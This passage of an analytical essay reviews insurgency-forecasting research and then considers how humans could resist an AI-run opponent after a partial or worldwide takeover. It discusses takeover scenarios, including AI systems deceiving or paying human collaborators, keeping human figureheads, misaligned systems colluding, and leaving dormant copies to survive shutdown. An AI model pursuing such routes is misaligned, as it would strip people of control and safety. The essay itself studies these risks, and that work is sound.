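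| Risk needed for an alarm | New conflicts caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 30 percent | 2 | 29 | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | 15 | 245 | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 24 | 495 | 5 percent |

Random alarms would have been right about 3 percent of the time, so the model did have some predictive value. The test was also harsh, because it left each country's income and politics as they were in 1999 and took the new conflicts from UCDP, which includes much smaller ones than Fearon and Laitin studied. Ward and Metternich's team acknowledge that Fearon and Laitin were trying to explain civil wars, not forecast them. But governments that use such research to decide where to send aid or troops are treating it as a forecast.

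### RAND's scorecard and Afghanistan

RAND's counterinsurgency scorecard is the best-known tool for forecasting who wins. Its first version gave a government one point for each of 15 good practices, such as providing basic services, and subtracted one for each of 12 bad ones, such as collective punishment. In the 30 wars used to build it, every government that scored +5 or more won, and every one that scored zero or less lost. RAND counted each mixed outcome as a win for the side it favored.

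Even meaningless factors can produce a record almost as good as this perfect one if they are chosen after the results are known. Suppose researchers take 30 past wars, of which governments won eight, as in RAND's data. They ask 100 meaningless yes-or-no questions about each war and answer every one by tossing a coin. They then keep the 27 questions whose answers best match the results, and count each as a good or bad factor according to which side it seemed to favor. The governments that won would score on average about nine points more than those that lost. The scorecard would typically sort all but one or two of the wars correctly, but it would be no help in predicting the next one.

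Most of RAND's factors come from theories of counterinsurgency, so they are not meaningless. But the analysts who scored them already knew who had won. The scores also describe the decisive phase of each war, which was usually the last. A government that is about to win will find it easier to provide services and make people feel secure, so a high score may partly reflect that the government was already winning. RAND warns that sorting past wins from losses perfectly doesn't guarantee success with other cases.

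According to a comment in Small Wars Journal, the scholars Rovner and Hoyt attacked the RAND study by citing Sri Lanka's 2009 victory over the Tamil Tigers, which came just after the period the study covered. The commenter, who had built a similar model with Max Manwaring, replied that a few exceptions are only a reason for more research, and that their own model had failed to fit five of its 43 cases. That is a fair defense of a theory about what usually helps, but exceptions matter more for a tool meant to judge one particular war.

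Afghanistan was a real test because RAND scored it during the war. Eleven experts rated each factor anonymously in early 2011, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. They were told to assume the worst, so they counted a good practice only if it was present in most of the area of conflict. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise two years later with a version based on 71 wars and only 11 bad practices. *COIN Scorecard Update* (Paul and Clarke, 2016) reported a third round, from 2015.

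| Year | Good | Bad | Total | Lowest past government win | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 | +5 | Between past losses and wins |
| 2013 | 8 | 6 | +2 | +2 | Level with the weakest winners |
| 2015 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2 | +2 | Level with the weakest winners |

Between 2011 and 2013 Afghanistan's total fell, but its position improved because the larger set of wars included governments that had won with a total of only +2. Paul and colleagues thought the new position suggested overall progress, although the Afghan government had more bad practices than before and no more good ones. The 2011 and 2013 versions aren't exactly comparable.

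In all 71 past wars, a positive total had meant a government victory. In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul.

The totals were misleading because adding up equally weighted factors hid the most important ones, but some of the individual ratings were good warnings. In 2011 the experts found only one of ten signs that the Taliban were losing supplies, money or recruits, whereas every government that won one of the 30 wars had at least three. In 2013 and 2015 the experts also doubted the commitment of the Afghan forces. A reader who looked only at whether the government had cut off the insurgents' support would have expected it to lose, or at least not to win.

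The government's collapse in 2021 doesn't clearly count against the scorecard, because nobody scored Afghanistan that year. The earlier scores included advantages that depended on foreign forces, such as control of the air, and the 2013 panel feared that the government would lose some of its good practices once those forces left. In 2015 Paul and Clarke didn't predict a government victory. They expected that a stalemate could lead to a negotiated settlement, and they recommended continued American support. The scorecard might have given the right answer in 2021, but by then anyone could see the collapse without it.

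### The fall of Assad

Syria is a second test, and none of the datasets above includes its outcome. In late November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked from Idlib, in the northwest. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on December 8, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. The table compares both wars with some of the main predictors of insurgent victory.

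| Predictor | Afghanistan, 2021 | Syria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government loses foreign backing | Yes, American forces left | Mostly, as its backers were busy or weakened |
| Insurgents have a haven | Yes, in Pakistan | Yes, in Idlib, behind Turkish troops |
| One rebel group dominates | Yes | Partly, as HTS led but others fought too |
| Most people live in the countryside | Yes | No |
| Government can afford to give up | The United States could, Kabul couldn't | No |

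Foreign backing fits Assad's fall best because it had changed. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Syria's army had plenty of tanks, which Lyall and Wilson link to defeat, but it also had them when it recaptured most of the country with Russian and Iranian help. Idlib had been a rebel haven for years. These constant factors may have made the government vulnerable, but they can't explain why it fell when it did.

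Many of Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts even though he had everything to lose, which counts against judging resolve by what the ruler has at stake. They deserted during an armed offensive, although Stephan and Chenoweth expect violence to make soldiers less likely to defect.

The right predictors are easy to pick out now that Assad's government in Syria has fallen. In 2023 the Arab League readmitted Syria, largely because its members thought Assad had survived. A researcher who closed a dataset that year might have coded the war as a government victory or a draw, and would then have looked for the reasons Assad had won.

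### Forecasts of violence in 2025 and 2026

Conflict forecasting has become a field of its own since Ward and colleagues tested Fearon and Laitin's model, but it predicts how much violence there will be, not who will win. The standard benchmark is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which predicts monthly deaths for countries and for squares about 55 kilometers across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier competition, most models did worse than a simple forecast that the number of deaths would not change. Even the most sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places. They have few outbreaks to learn from, since 99 percent of the monthly figures for the squares are zero.

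Recent models still get most of their skill from past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only past violence and came close to the best VIEWS forecast over 36 months, and did better over the first three. Given one place that had violence and one that didn't, its model gives the first a higher risk about 93 percent of the time. But violence is so rare that most of the model's alarms are still false. Its average precision, which measures how many alarms are right across stricter and looser settings, was only 0.27.

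*The geometry of conflict* (2026) introduces a model that makes forecasts by matching similar patterns in past conflicts. In one example, the paper compares it with VIEWS, an older model, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and the newer model predicted that many in eight. The actual number of such squares was seven. The example probably shows the newer model at its best, because it comes from the paper that introduces it.

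Researchers now test language models on this task too. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) asks them whether deaths in a conflict will rise at least 30 percent above their recent level within two weeks. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and deaths rose that much in 21 percent of them. A model that always answered no would be right 79 percent of the time, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of skill.

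Testing predictions of who wins would take much longer. Researchers would have to publish a forecast for every ongoing insurgency and wait for the wars to end. In Fearon's data, about 1.8 civil wars ended each year, so even a test with 30 cases, as many as RAND originally used, would take about 17 years.

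## How an AI-run opponent would differ from a state

Every war in these datasets had humans on both sides, so none of the statistics applies directly to an AI-run opponent. For example, even the most mechanized armies in Lyall and Wilson's data had 11 soldiers per vehicle, and an army of robots would have no soldiers. Their model would put the robot army in the group with the worst record against insurgents, but that prediction makes sense only if robots learn as little about the people around them as soldiers in armored vehicles do.

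A predictor therefore applies to an AI-run opponent only if the mechanism behind it does, and many of the statistical results combine several mechanisms. Foreign occupiers, for example, may lose because they provoke nationalist resistance, because they have less at stake than the insurgents, or because they can go home. An AI-run opponent might provoke the same resistance but have as much at stake as the insurgents and nowhere to withdraw to.

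It also matters how much stronger the opponent is. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by winning. If AI systems were that much stronger than humans, no predictor of insurgent success would matter. The predictors are worth examining for an opponent strong enough to rule but weak enough for resistance to harm it.

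### Local information

The better an AI-run opponent's machines could identify insurgents on their own, the less it would depend on informers. In Berman and colleagues' model, the government's chance of gaining control is $h(m) \times i$, where $h(m)$ depends on its military effort $m$, and $i$ is 1 if the community informs and 0 if it doesn't. The government therefore has no chance of gaining control unless the community informs.

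Suppose that machines can also identify the insurgents without informers, with probability $s$. The chance of control becomes

$$p = h(m)\,[1-(1-i)(1-s)].$$

The table uses an invented value of 60 percent for $h(m)$.

| Chance that machines identify the insurgents unaided | Chance of control if civilians stay silent | Chance of control if they inform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent |
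| 90 percent | 54 percent | 60 percent |

As surveillance improves, civilians' silence protects insurgents less. The opponent also gains less from tips, so it has less reason to provide services or spare bystanders.

Finding insurgents by watching a whole population requires extreme accuracy, however. Suppose 2,000 insurgents live among 2 million people, and a system flags 99 percent of the insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,980 insurgents and 19,980 bystanders, so only 9 percent of the people flagged would be insurgents. Attacking everyone it flagged would be close to indiscriminate violence. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of bystanders, 91 percent of the people flagged would be insurgents.

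The insurgents would keep their advantage if machines could not use the traces people leave to tell what they are doing. That might require the insurgents to give up phones and meet only in person. Hiding this way hampers insurgents, as it did under American drones in Pakistan.

### Casualties and a home public

Insurgents have often beaten stronger states by making the war unpopular with the state's own public. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, says that the human toll of sending soldiers is a political barrier to war and that autonomous weapons lower this barrier. Armies already accept machine losses that they would not accept among soldiers. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The Russians or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the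 seventh brought him back alive.

An AI-run opponent would not have to answer to voters or soldiers' families, so insurgents would have to make the war use more materials and energy than the opponent could spare. That could be very difficult. A Ukrainian ground robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal. If each robot cost $20,000, losing 1,000 a month would cost the opponent $240 million a year, which it could easily afford even if its economy were only the size of a medium-sized country's. Losses would matter more if the opponent had few factories or needed parts it could not replace.

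A long war might still divide an AI-run opponent. Mack expected long wars to cause disagreements within a dictatorship's elite, and several AI systems with different goals might also disagree. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs, because systems that think differently may have more trouble acting together.

### The option to leave

France could withdraw from Algeria and continue to govern at home. An AI-run opponent that ruled everywhere would have no separate home territory to withdraw to, so it might fight as hard as a government facing rebels in its own capital. It could still abandon a region that had no mines, power plants or data centers it needed. Insurgents could win there by making the region take more effort to control than it was worth, though the opponent would remain in power elsewhere.

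A negotiated withdrawal would be harder. Fearon argued that rebels can't trust a government to honor a promise of self-rule once it recovers its strength. Goldstein sees the same problem with AI systems, whose capabilities could grow suddenly after an agreement. Some likely demands would also change who was stronger, such as an off switch, which would take power from the AI systems, or permission for them to improve themselves without limit, which would take power from humans.

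Goldstein proposes giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that they and humans would have a border to respect. The territory would also give AI systems somewhere to withdraw to, which has helped end many human military occupations.

### Restraint toward civilians

Guerrillas who live among civilians depend on their enemy not killing everyone. Goldstein uses a simple game to explain why warring sides sometimes hold back. Each side chooses total or limited war, and the table gives one side's payoff.

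| | Other side fights a total war | Other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a total war** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Limit the war** | 0 | 0.4 |

Let $q$ be the chance that the other side will hold back. A total war is then worth $0.1 + 0.2q$ on average and a limited war $0.4q$, so each side expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks $q$ is above one half.

Human enemies can form that expectation because they recognize the same limits, such as a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Both sides also have people and cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and a biological weapon would threaten only the humans. Goldstein concludes that a war between AI systems and humans could easily become total. One remedy he mentions is to publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing center that humans would destroy if the city were attacked.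 But some computing centers may be inside human cities, so retaliation could kill the people it was meant to protect.

An AI-run opponent might spare civilians for other reasons. It might need their work, want to trade with them, or have values that forbid killing them. If none of these applied, guerrillas could lose the civilians who provide their food, recruits and hiding places.

### Workers, soldiers and taxes

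*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI could free rulers from needing people who can refuse to obey. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces with humans, who may refuse orders. If it treats the population they come from too badly, the security forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Most governments also rely on citizens' taxes. Oil states that don't need those taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens, and the paper predicts that AI will put other states in the same position.

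The AI company Anthropic raises the same concern in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. People who seize power illegitimately have needed "many hands", and AI could do the work instead. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

If AI systems really behaved this way, some might defect from an AI-run opponent. But that would depend on their training still working after humans had lost control. If the opponent's systems ignored human authority, there would be little reason to count on this part of their training.

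Human defection would still work wherever the opponent needed people and could not replace them quickly. For example, a strike by the technicians who maintain its power stations might stop it. People would lose leverage with each job that machines took over, so the timing of defection would be important.

### How far armed forces still need people

In Ukraine, robots already do some of an army's work. According to Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) cites Defence Ministry figures showing that supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, an average growth of about 19 percent a month.

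Ground robots do much less fighting than supply work. In one brigade that Bidochko describes, about 95 percent of their tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. She concludes that the robots mainly take over labor and add little killing power.

An attack with no soldiers present can still involve many people. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial drones and two ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Human operators controlled all five machines. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine made such an attack on Russian positions in November, but that Russian drones stopped the robots.

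The link between operator and robot is a weak point. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a member of a bomb disposal team says lost communication was the most common cause of failure. When that happened, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand. A robot that made its own decisions would not need the link, but Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a Ukrainian technology company, told The Strategist that obstacles on the ground make such software especially hard to develop. Some Ukrainian robots already use AI to spot targets for their operators, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

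Robots can also take prisoners. A Ukrainian official said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to uncrewed systems in one winter, according to the Lowy Institute. This suggests that people will submit to machines on a battlefield, but it doesn't show that machines could govern a town.

The evidence on surveillance and industry is thinner. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will make surveillance broader and more accurate, and perhaps stop unrest before it starts, but these are forecasts and don't measure how many people such a system would need. In Ukraine, people still train as robot operators and run the companies that build the robots. A force that depends on these people could not survive if they refused to work, even if it sent no soldiers to the front.

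### Whether machines could occupy a country

AI systems with roughly human abilities might become numerous enough to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. If training takes $10^{30}$ operations and each copy uses $10^{14}$ a second, the computing power for one training run could run about 317 million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

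These copies would need robots to patrol a street, but 317 million of them would be about one for every 25 people on Earth. A human government could hardly afford a full-time analyst for every 25 citizens, and insurgents can hide partly because analysts are scarce.

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes a related argument about human states. Gunpowder weapons made large numbers of ordinary soldiers decisive in war, which gave rulers a reason to seek wide support. The essay suggests that smart, mass-produced weapons may remove that reason. Robot soldiers might follow orders that humans would refuse, and finding and killing dissenters might become cheap. Rulers could then ignore mass protests, although individual hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems.

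One commenter disputed the essay's history, pointing out that pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of armored cavalry by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Another disputed its forecast, arguing that drones in Ukraine have made expensive armor less important but left infantry as important as ever.

The main objection, raised by one critic, is that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept an occupying government, and that without this acceptance a ruler gets little from a modern economy. A reader who disagreed answered that a ruler with robots would need only the mines and other resources for making more robots. The critic replied that insurgents could deny the ruler those resources too, unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby.

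The two sides mostly agree about what would happen but disagree about what the ruler would be willing to do. The critic's argument applies well to a state that is reluctant to commit mass killing, but it applies to an AI-run opponent only if something restrains that opponent.

An insurgency's chances also depend on how much the opponent has to protect. Insurgents can attack long power lines and railways at many points, but an opponent that needed only a few compact sites could concentrate its robots there. A commenter argued that some wars don't require occupation, because the attacker only wants to destroy the enemy's ability to fight. An AI-run opponent with that aim could leave people alone in most places and attack whenever they began to build weapons.

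### Human collaborators

Until AI systems controlled enough robots, they would need people to act for them by owning property, maintaining computers and perhaps fighting. They could pay, deceive or threaten these people, or promise them a good position under the new rulers.

Kokotajlo (2020) draws a comparison with the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro started with 168 soldiers, seized the Inca emperor and later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

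Kokotajlo infers that AI systems might take over by advising one human faction in a war against another. The advisers could end up in charge and use obedient humans to put down the rest. He adds that the Spanish won even though they were also fighting each other, which counts against relying on divisions among AI systems.

He also cautions that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. The Aztecs were fighting during a smallpox epidemic, and the Incas had a plague and a civil war. But the role of local allies fits the research on counterinsurgency. If AI systems could recruit as well as Cortés did, they would not have to rely on machines alone to solve the identification problem.

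The Mamluks of medieval Egypt show how armed servants can take over a state. They were slave soldiers, bought as boys and trained for years to be loyal to the sultan. In 1250 a group of them killed the new sultan, Turanshah, then put his father's widow and later a child prince on the throne to make the change look legitimate. Mamluks ruled until 1517. Similarly, AI systems that already ran a government's armed forces could keep human leaders as figureheads, and many officials might keep obeying familiar orders.

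An important limit of the comparison is that the Mamluks depended on other people in ways that AI systems with automated factories would not. The Mamluks needed peasants to grow food and pay taxes, so they had reason to keep the population alive and productive. They also had to keep buying boys from abroad, since their own sons could not normally become Mamluks.

An AI-run opponent that relied on human collaborators would have some of the weaknesses of a human incumbent. The collaborators could desert, pass information to the insurgents or refuse an order, and insurgents could threaten them, as EOKA threatened informers in Cyprus. These weaknesses would last only as long as the opponent needed human help. After the Aztec empire fell, the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them conquer it.

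## What human resisters would keep against an AI-run opponent

Insurgents have also won because of their own advantages, such as a foreign sponsor or a cohesive movement. Many of these advantages came from places and people that the incumbent did not control, so resisters' chances would depend on how much of the world an AI-run opponent held. In a partial takeover, AI systems would rule one country while humans still governed the others and kept their own armies and industries, whereas a worldwide takeover would leave no independent government.

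### How long a takeover could stay partial

An AI-run country might come to dominate the others just by outgrowing them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once machines can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more machine workers, which produce more output. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so its output after $t$ years is

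$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ sets the speed. Suppose that an AI-run country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows 10 percent a year at first, and that the other countries trade only with each other.

| Year | Output of the AI-run country | Output of all the others | AI-run country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67 percent |
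| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so only the direction of the trend is meaningful. If the AI-run country started with less than half of world output, the others could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

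The other countries could keep up by copying the leader's technology. Forethought doubts that the United States could easily prevent this, because its companies compete to sell abroad. An AI-run country might have no competing companies. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also argued that human spies could not infiltrate a workforce of AI systems. However, most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries, so refusing to trade with them would be expensive.

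### Whether other countries could hold out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, prompted an exchange about whether other countries could defend themselves. In its worst ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can protect buildings against disease.

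Buterin says that such defenses would work only if local authorities outside the opponent's control ran physical security, and if the opponent could neither disable the defenses by hacking nor persuade people that they didn't need them. Even then, he doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter the opponent. For example, if the opponent valued success at 1 and failure at -3, attacking would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 75 percent. An opponent that was gaining power faster than everyone else could wait until its chances were that good.

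Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that the real event might be a "messy war" rather than a sudden victory. But he argues that surviving the first attack isn't enough, because France might have an unhackable power grid and still lose to a robot army built by the United States and China together. Another commenter in the same discussion, abramdemski, points out that the defenses would come from AI systems. If the best systems all belonged to the hostile coalition, those systems could supply poor defenses or none.

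Much of this disagreement is about how far ahead the leader would be. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo expects that to happen, because AI companies would merge and even a six-month lead might be too big. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought six months would matter less, since building robots and other physical infrastructure takes years.

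The size of the captured country matters too. Human governments could plausibly contain an AI-run country with an average economy. If the United States and China both fell to AIs, the takeover would still be partial, but the remaining countries would have little chance of winning a war against the AIs.

### Sponsors and rival AI systems

Sponsorship would help only if someone outside the opponent's control had a reason to support the resisters and a way to reach them. In a partial takeover, neighboring governments would have a reason, because they might be next. But they might be too frightened to help, or the opponent might offer them technology they badly wanted in exchange for staying out. Past insurgents did poorly after losing a state sponsor, so such an offer could hurt the resisters as much as a military defeat.

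After a worldwide takeover, only another AI system could be a powerful sponsor. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes how an AI might come to support weaker governments. The United States shuts down a misaligned system called Agent-4, but copies of it survive elsewhere. Agent-4 then offers dozens of governments the technology to keep up with the United States in exchange for computing power and influence. It still hopes to take over or to bargain for a large share of future resources, so it has reason to support these governments only while they are useful to it.

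Agent-4 also allies with the leading Chinese AI, so rivalry between AI systems doesn't guarantee humans a sponsor. In the discussion of Buterin's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned systems might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that any one of them could gain by exposing the others, and that humans could use courts and laws to make their promises believable. But Thane Ruthenis argued that humans couldn't check or enforce a bargain with a superintelligent system, which would betray them once they were no longer useful.

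Davidson's argument is stronger before a takeover, while humans still have courts, property and armies. Afterwards, humans would have little to offer. An AI sponsor might still help them in order to weaken a rival of its own, but they would be relying on that rivalry to last.

### Havens and hiding places

A haven abroad requires a border that the opponent can't or won't cross. A neighbor with nuclear weapons might provide one in a partial takeover, since even a very strong opponent might not risk its data centers. But the opponent can hack and persuade people across a border without sending an army, so a haven would also have to meet Buterin's second and third conditions. Under worldwide rule, the nearest thing to a haven would be an area the opponent had no use for, and resisters would be safe there only until it found a use for the area or began to see them as a threat.

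Mountains and forests would help resisters only if they still hid people from sensors. The online magazine UnHerd reports an estimate that drones cause 70 percent of casualties in Ukraine, where their cameras watch the battlefield constantly. In *Wars of None*, Meserole (2018) suggested that a state with enough cameras and processing power might track everyone without informers. He expected AI to strengthen insurgencies in weak states and give them fewer opportunities everywhere else. Cheap weapons with built-in AI could help insurgents if anyone could get them, which might be the case in a partial takeover but probably not in a worldwide one.

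Anastasopoulos and Lian are more skeptical that surveillance works in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Besides false alarms, they point out that people change their behavior once they know what a system looks for, and that officials distort the data to please their superiors. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, similarly expects people in China to stay inventive under the world's largest AI-based public surveillance system.

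An AI-run opponent might have no officials trying to please their superiors, and it could reduce false alarms with better sensors. Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about adaptation would still hold, though the opponent might adapt faster than people could. False alarms restrain a government partly because they anger the public, so an opponent that didn't need the public's cooperation could tolerate far more of them.

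Even good hiding places won't help resisters win if the opponent will never give in, but they could keep people alive until something else changes, such as the arrival of a rival AI system. Suppose such a change has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If the opponent has a 12 percent chance of destroying the resisters each year, they have about a 14 percent chance of surviving until the change comes. If hiding cuts the yearly risk to 2 percent, their chance rises to 50 percent. If no such change is possible, hiding only prolongs their survival.

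### Money, supplies and trust

Insurgents can fund themselves with contraband only if someone buys it. Diamonds and cocaine financed wars because buyers abroad had money and sellers abroad had weapons. Resisters in an AI-run country might still trade with the outside world, but after a worldwide takeover they would need a human economy that the opponent ignored. Farming and barter could keep them fed, but it is much harder to see how they could supply a long war against an opponent with automated factories.

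Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, expects future insurgents to organize largely online, raise money through cybercrime and dark web donations, and fight mainly over public opinion. He thinks this would give them an advantage over slow state bureaucracies. But it would probably put them at a disadvantage against an AI-run opponent, because they would depend on the networks that the opponent could best watch and manipulate.

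Control of digital systems can also keep people from meeting. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that during a 2022 bank crisis in China's Henan province, officials stopped depositors from traveling to a protest by remotely switching their pandemic health codes to red. Abuses like this fed the anger behind later protests. The officials' superiors had to respond to that anger, but an AI-run opponent might not.

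A movement can hold together only if its members know whom they are dealing with. Rebel groups have often relied on prewar ties, which would matter more if AI could convincingly imitate a comrade's voice or invent evidence that a leader was a traitor. Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and can detect manipulation. Kokotajlo answers that in the worst ending of *AI 2027*, humans never learn how to make AI loyal to anyone. If the opponent exists because humans failed to solve that problem, the resisters' assistants may be unreliable for the same reason.

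Small groups that trust each other could probably survive an AI-run opponent better than a large organization could, but loose networks seem better at surviving than at winning.

### Whether revolution would still be possible

Some revolutions have succeeded because security forces held back, as East Germany's did in Leipzig in 1989. Robot soldiers could remove that check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize a state, says a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually extend to the rest of the world.

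One participant in the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued that revolution remains possible because protesters can always force a ruler to choose between making concessions, letting them set up a rival government and starting to shoot. The participant thought shooting was risky because it could force the government to fight an occupation at home, and guessed, based on governments that relied on people, that governments lose such fights 5 to 20 percent of the time.

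Iran's recent protests show that an uprising can fail even when surveillance doesn't prevent it. AI-driven street cameras did not stop millions from joining the protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The government needed men who were willing to shoot, but an AI-run opponent with enough robots would not. A revolution could succeed against such an opponent only if the opponent still needed people or something restrained it from killing them.

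Dividing control of the armed forces might preserve some of the old check. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Finnveden's objection also applies here, because systems from different suppliers might all be misaligned and cooperate with each other.

### Goals a weak side could reach

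Resisters who couldn't replace an AI-run opponent might still delay it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that a struggle between humans and superintelligent AI might be long, because power takes time to accumulate. Delay would help resisters most early on, while the opponent still needed human workers and other countries were building their defenses. Later, delay could favor the opponent, as in the growth model above.

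A bargain would require resisters to have something the opponent wanted and could not easily take. It would also require a way to punish cheating. Both are more likely in a partial takeover, where independent governments could enforce an agreement by cutting off trade.

Resisters might also try to cut the opponent off from something it needs. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that an AI system operating worldwide would depend on data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Losing any of these could prevent it from operating at that scale, but it might survive locally with only some of them. It could also leave dormant copies behind and return when humans restored the infrastructure.

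People need much of the same infrastructure as an AI-run opponent. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power or digital networks could threaten food supplies and lives on an enormous scale, so cutting them off could hurt humans more than the opponent. He proposes preparing food, medicine and backup power in advance, and keeping human control over ways to shut down energy systems. These measures could turn an irreversible loss of control into one that people could reverse, but only by accepting severe harm. They would be much harder to put in place after a takeover.

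### The predictors compared

The table's entries are judgments, not statistical estimates. They assume an opponent strong enough to rule but weak enough for resistance to harm. In the partial case, they also assume that the countries outside have substantial economies and armies.

| Predictor of insurgent success | What would have to be true for it to help | Partial takeover | Worldwide takeover |
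|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent lacks local information | Machines can't identify resisters without informers | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Opponent is less resolved | It has less at stake or must answer to people who bear the costs | Unlikely, except outside its home territory | Very unlikely |
| Opponent can leave | It can do without the territory | Possible outside its home territory | Only in areas it doesn't need |
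| Soldiers or workers defect | It needs people it can't quickly replace | Strong early, then fading | Strong early, then fading |
| Mass unarmed protest | It needs cooperation or has limits on killing | Possible | Unlikely after automation |
| Weak state | It can't police all its territory | Likely early | Possible early |
| Outside sponsor | An independent state or rival AI is willing and able to help | Likely | Only from a rival AI |
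| Safe haven | It can't or won't enter some area | Likely, if the host can defend itself | Unlikely to last |
| Rough terrain | Sensors can't find people, and surviving leads to something more | Possible | Helps survival more than victory |
| Money and supplies | Resisters can use an economy it doesn't run | Likely | Very unlikely on a large scale |
| Cohesion | Resisters can communicate and verify who is who | Possible | Possible in small groups |
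| Suitable strategy | Delay, bargaining or denial achieves something | Likely | Possible early |

Resisters can't add these rows up as independent chances, because one loss could affect several of them. One friendly country could provide money, weapons and a haven, and its defeat would remove all three. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* argues that the outcome depends critically on what the rogue system is up against. It warns that humans who shut down all their own AI systems might lose the only ones able to compete with the rogue system. But keeping those systems running would help only if they stayed on the humans' side.
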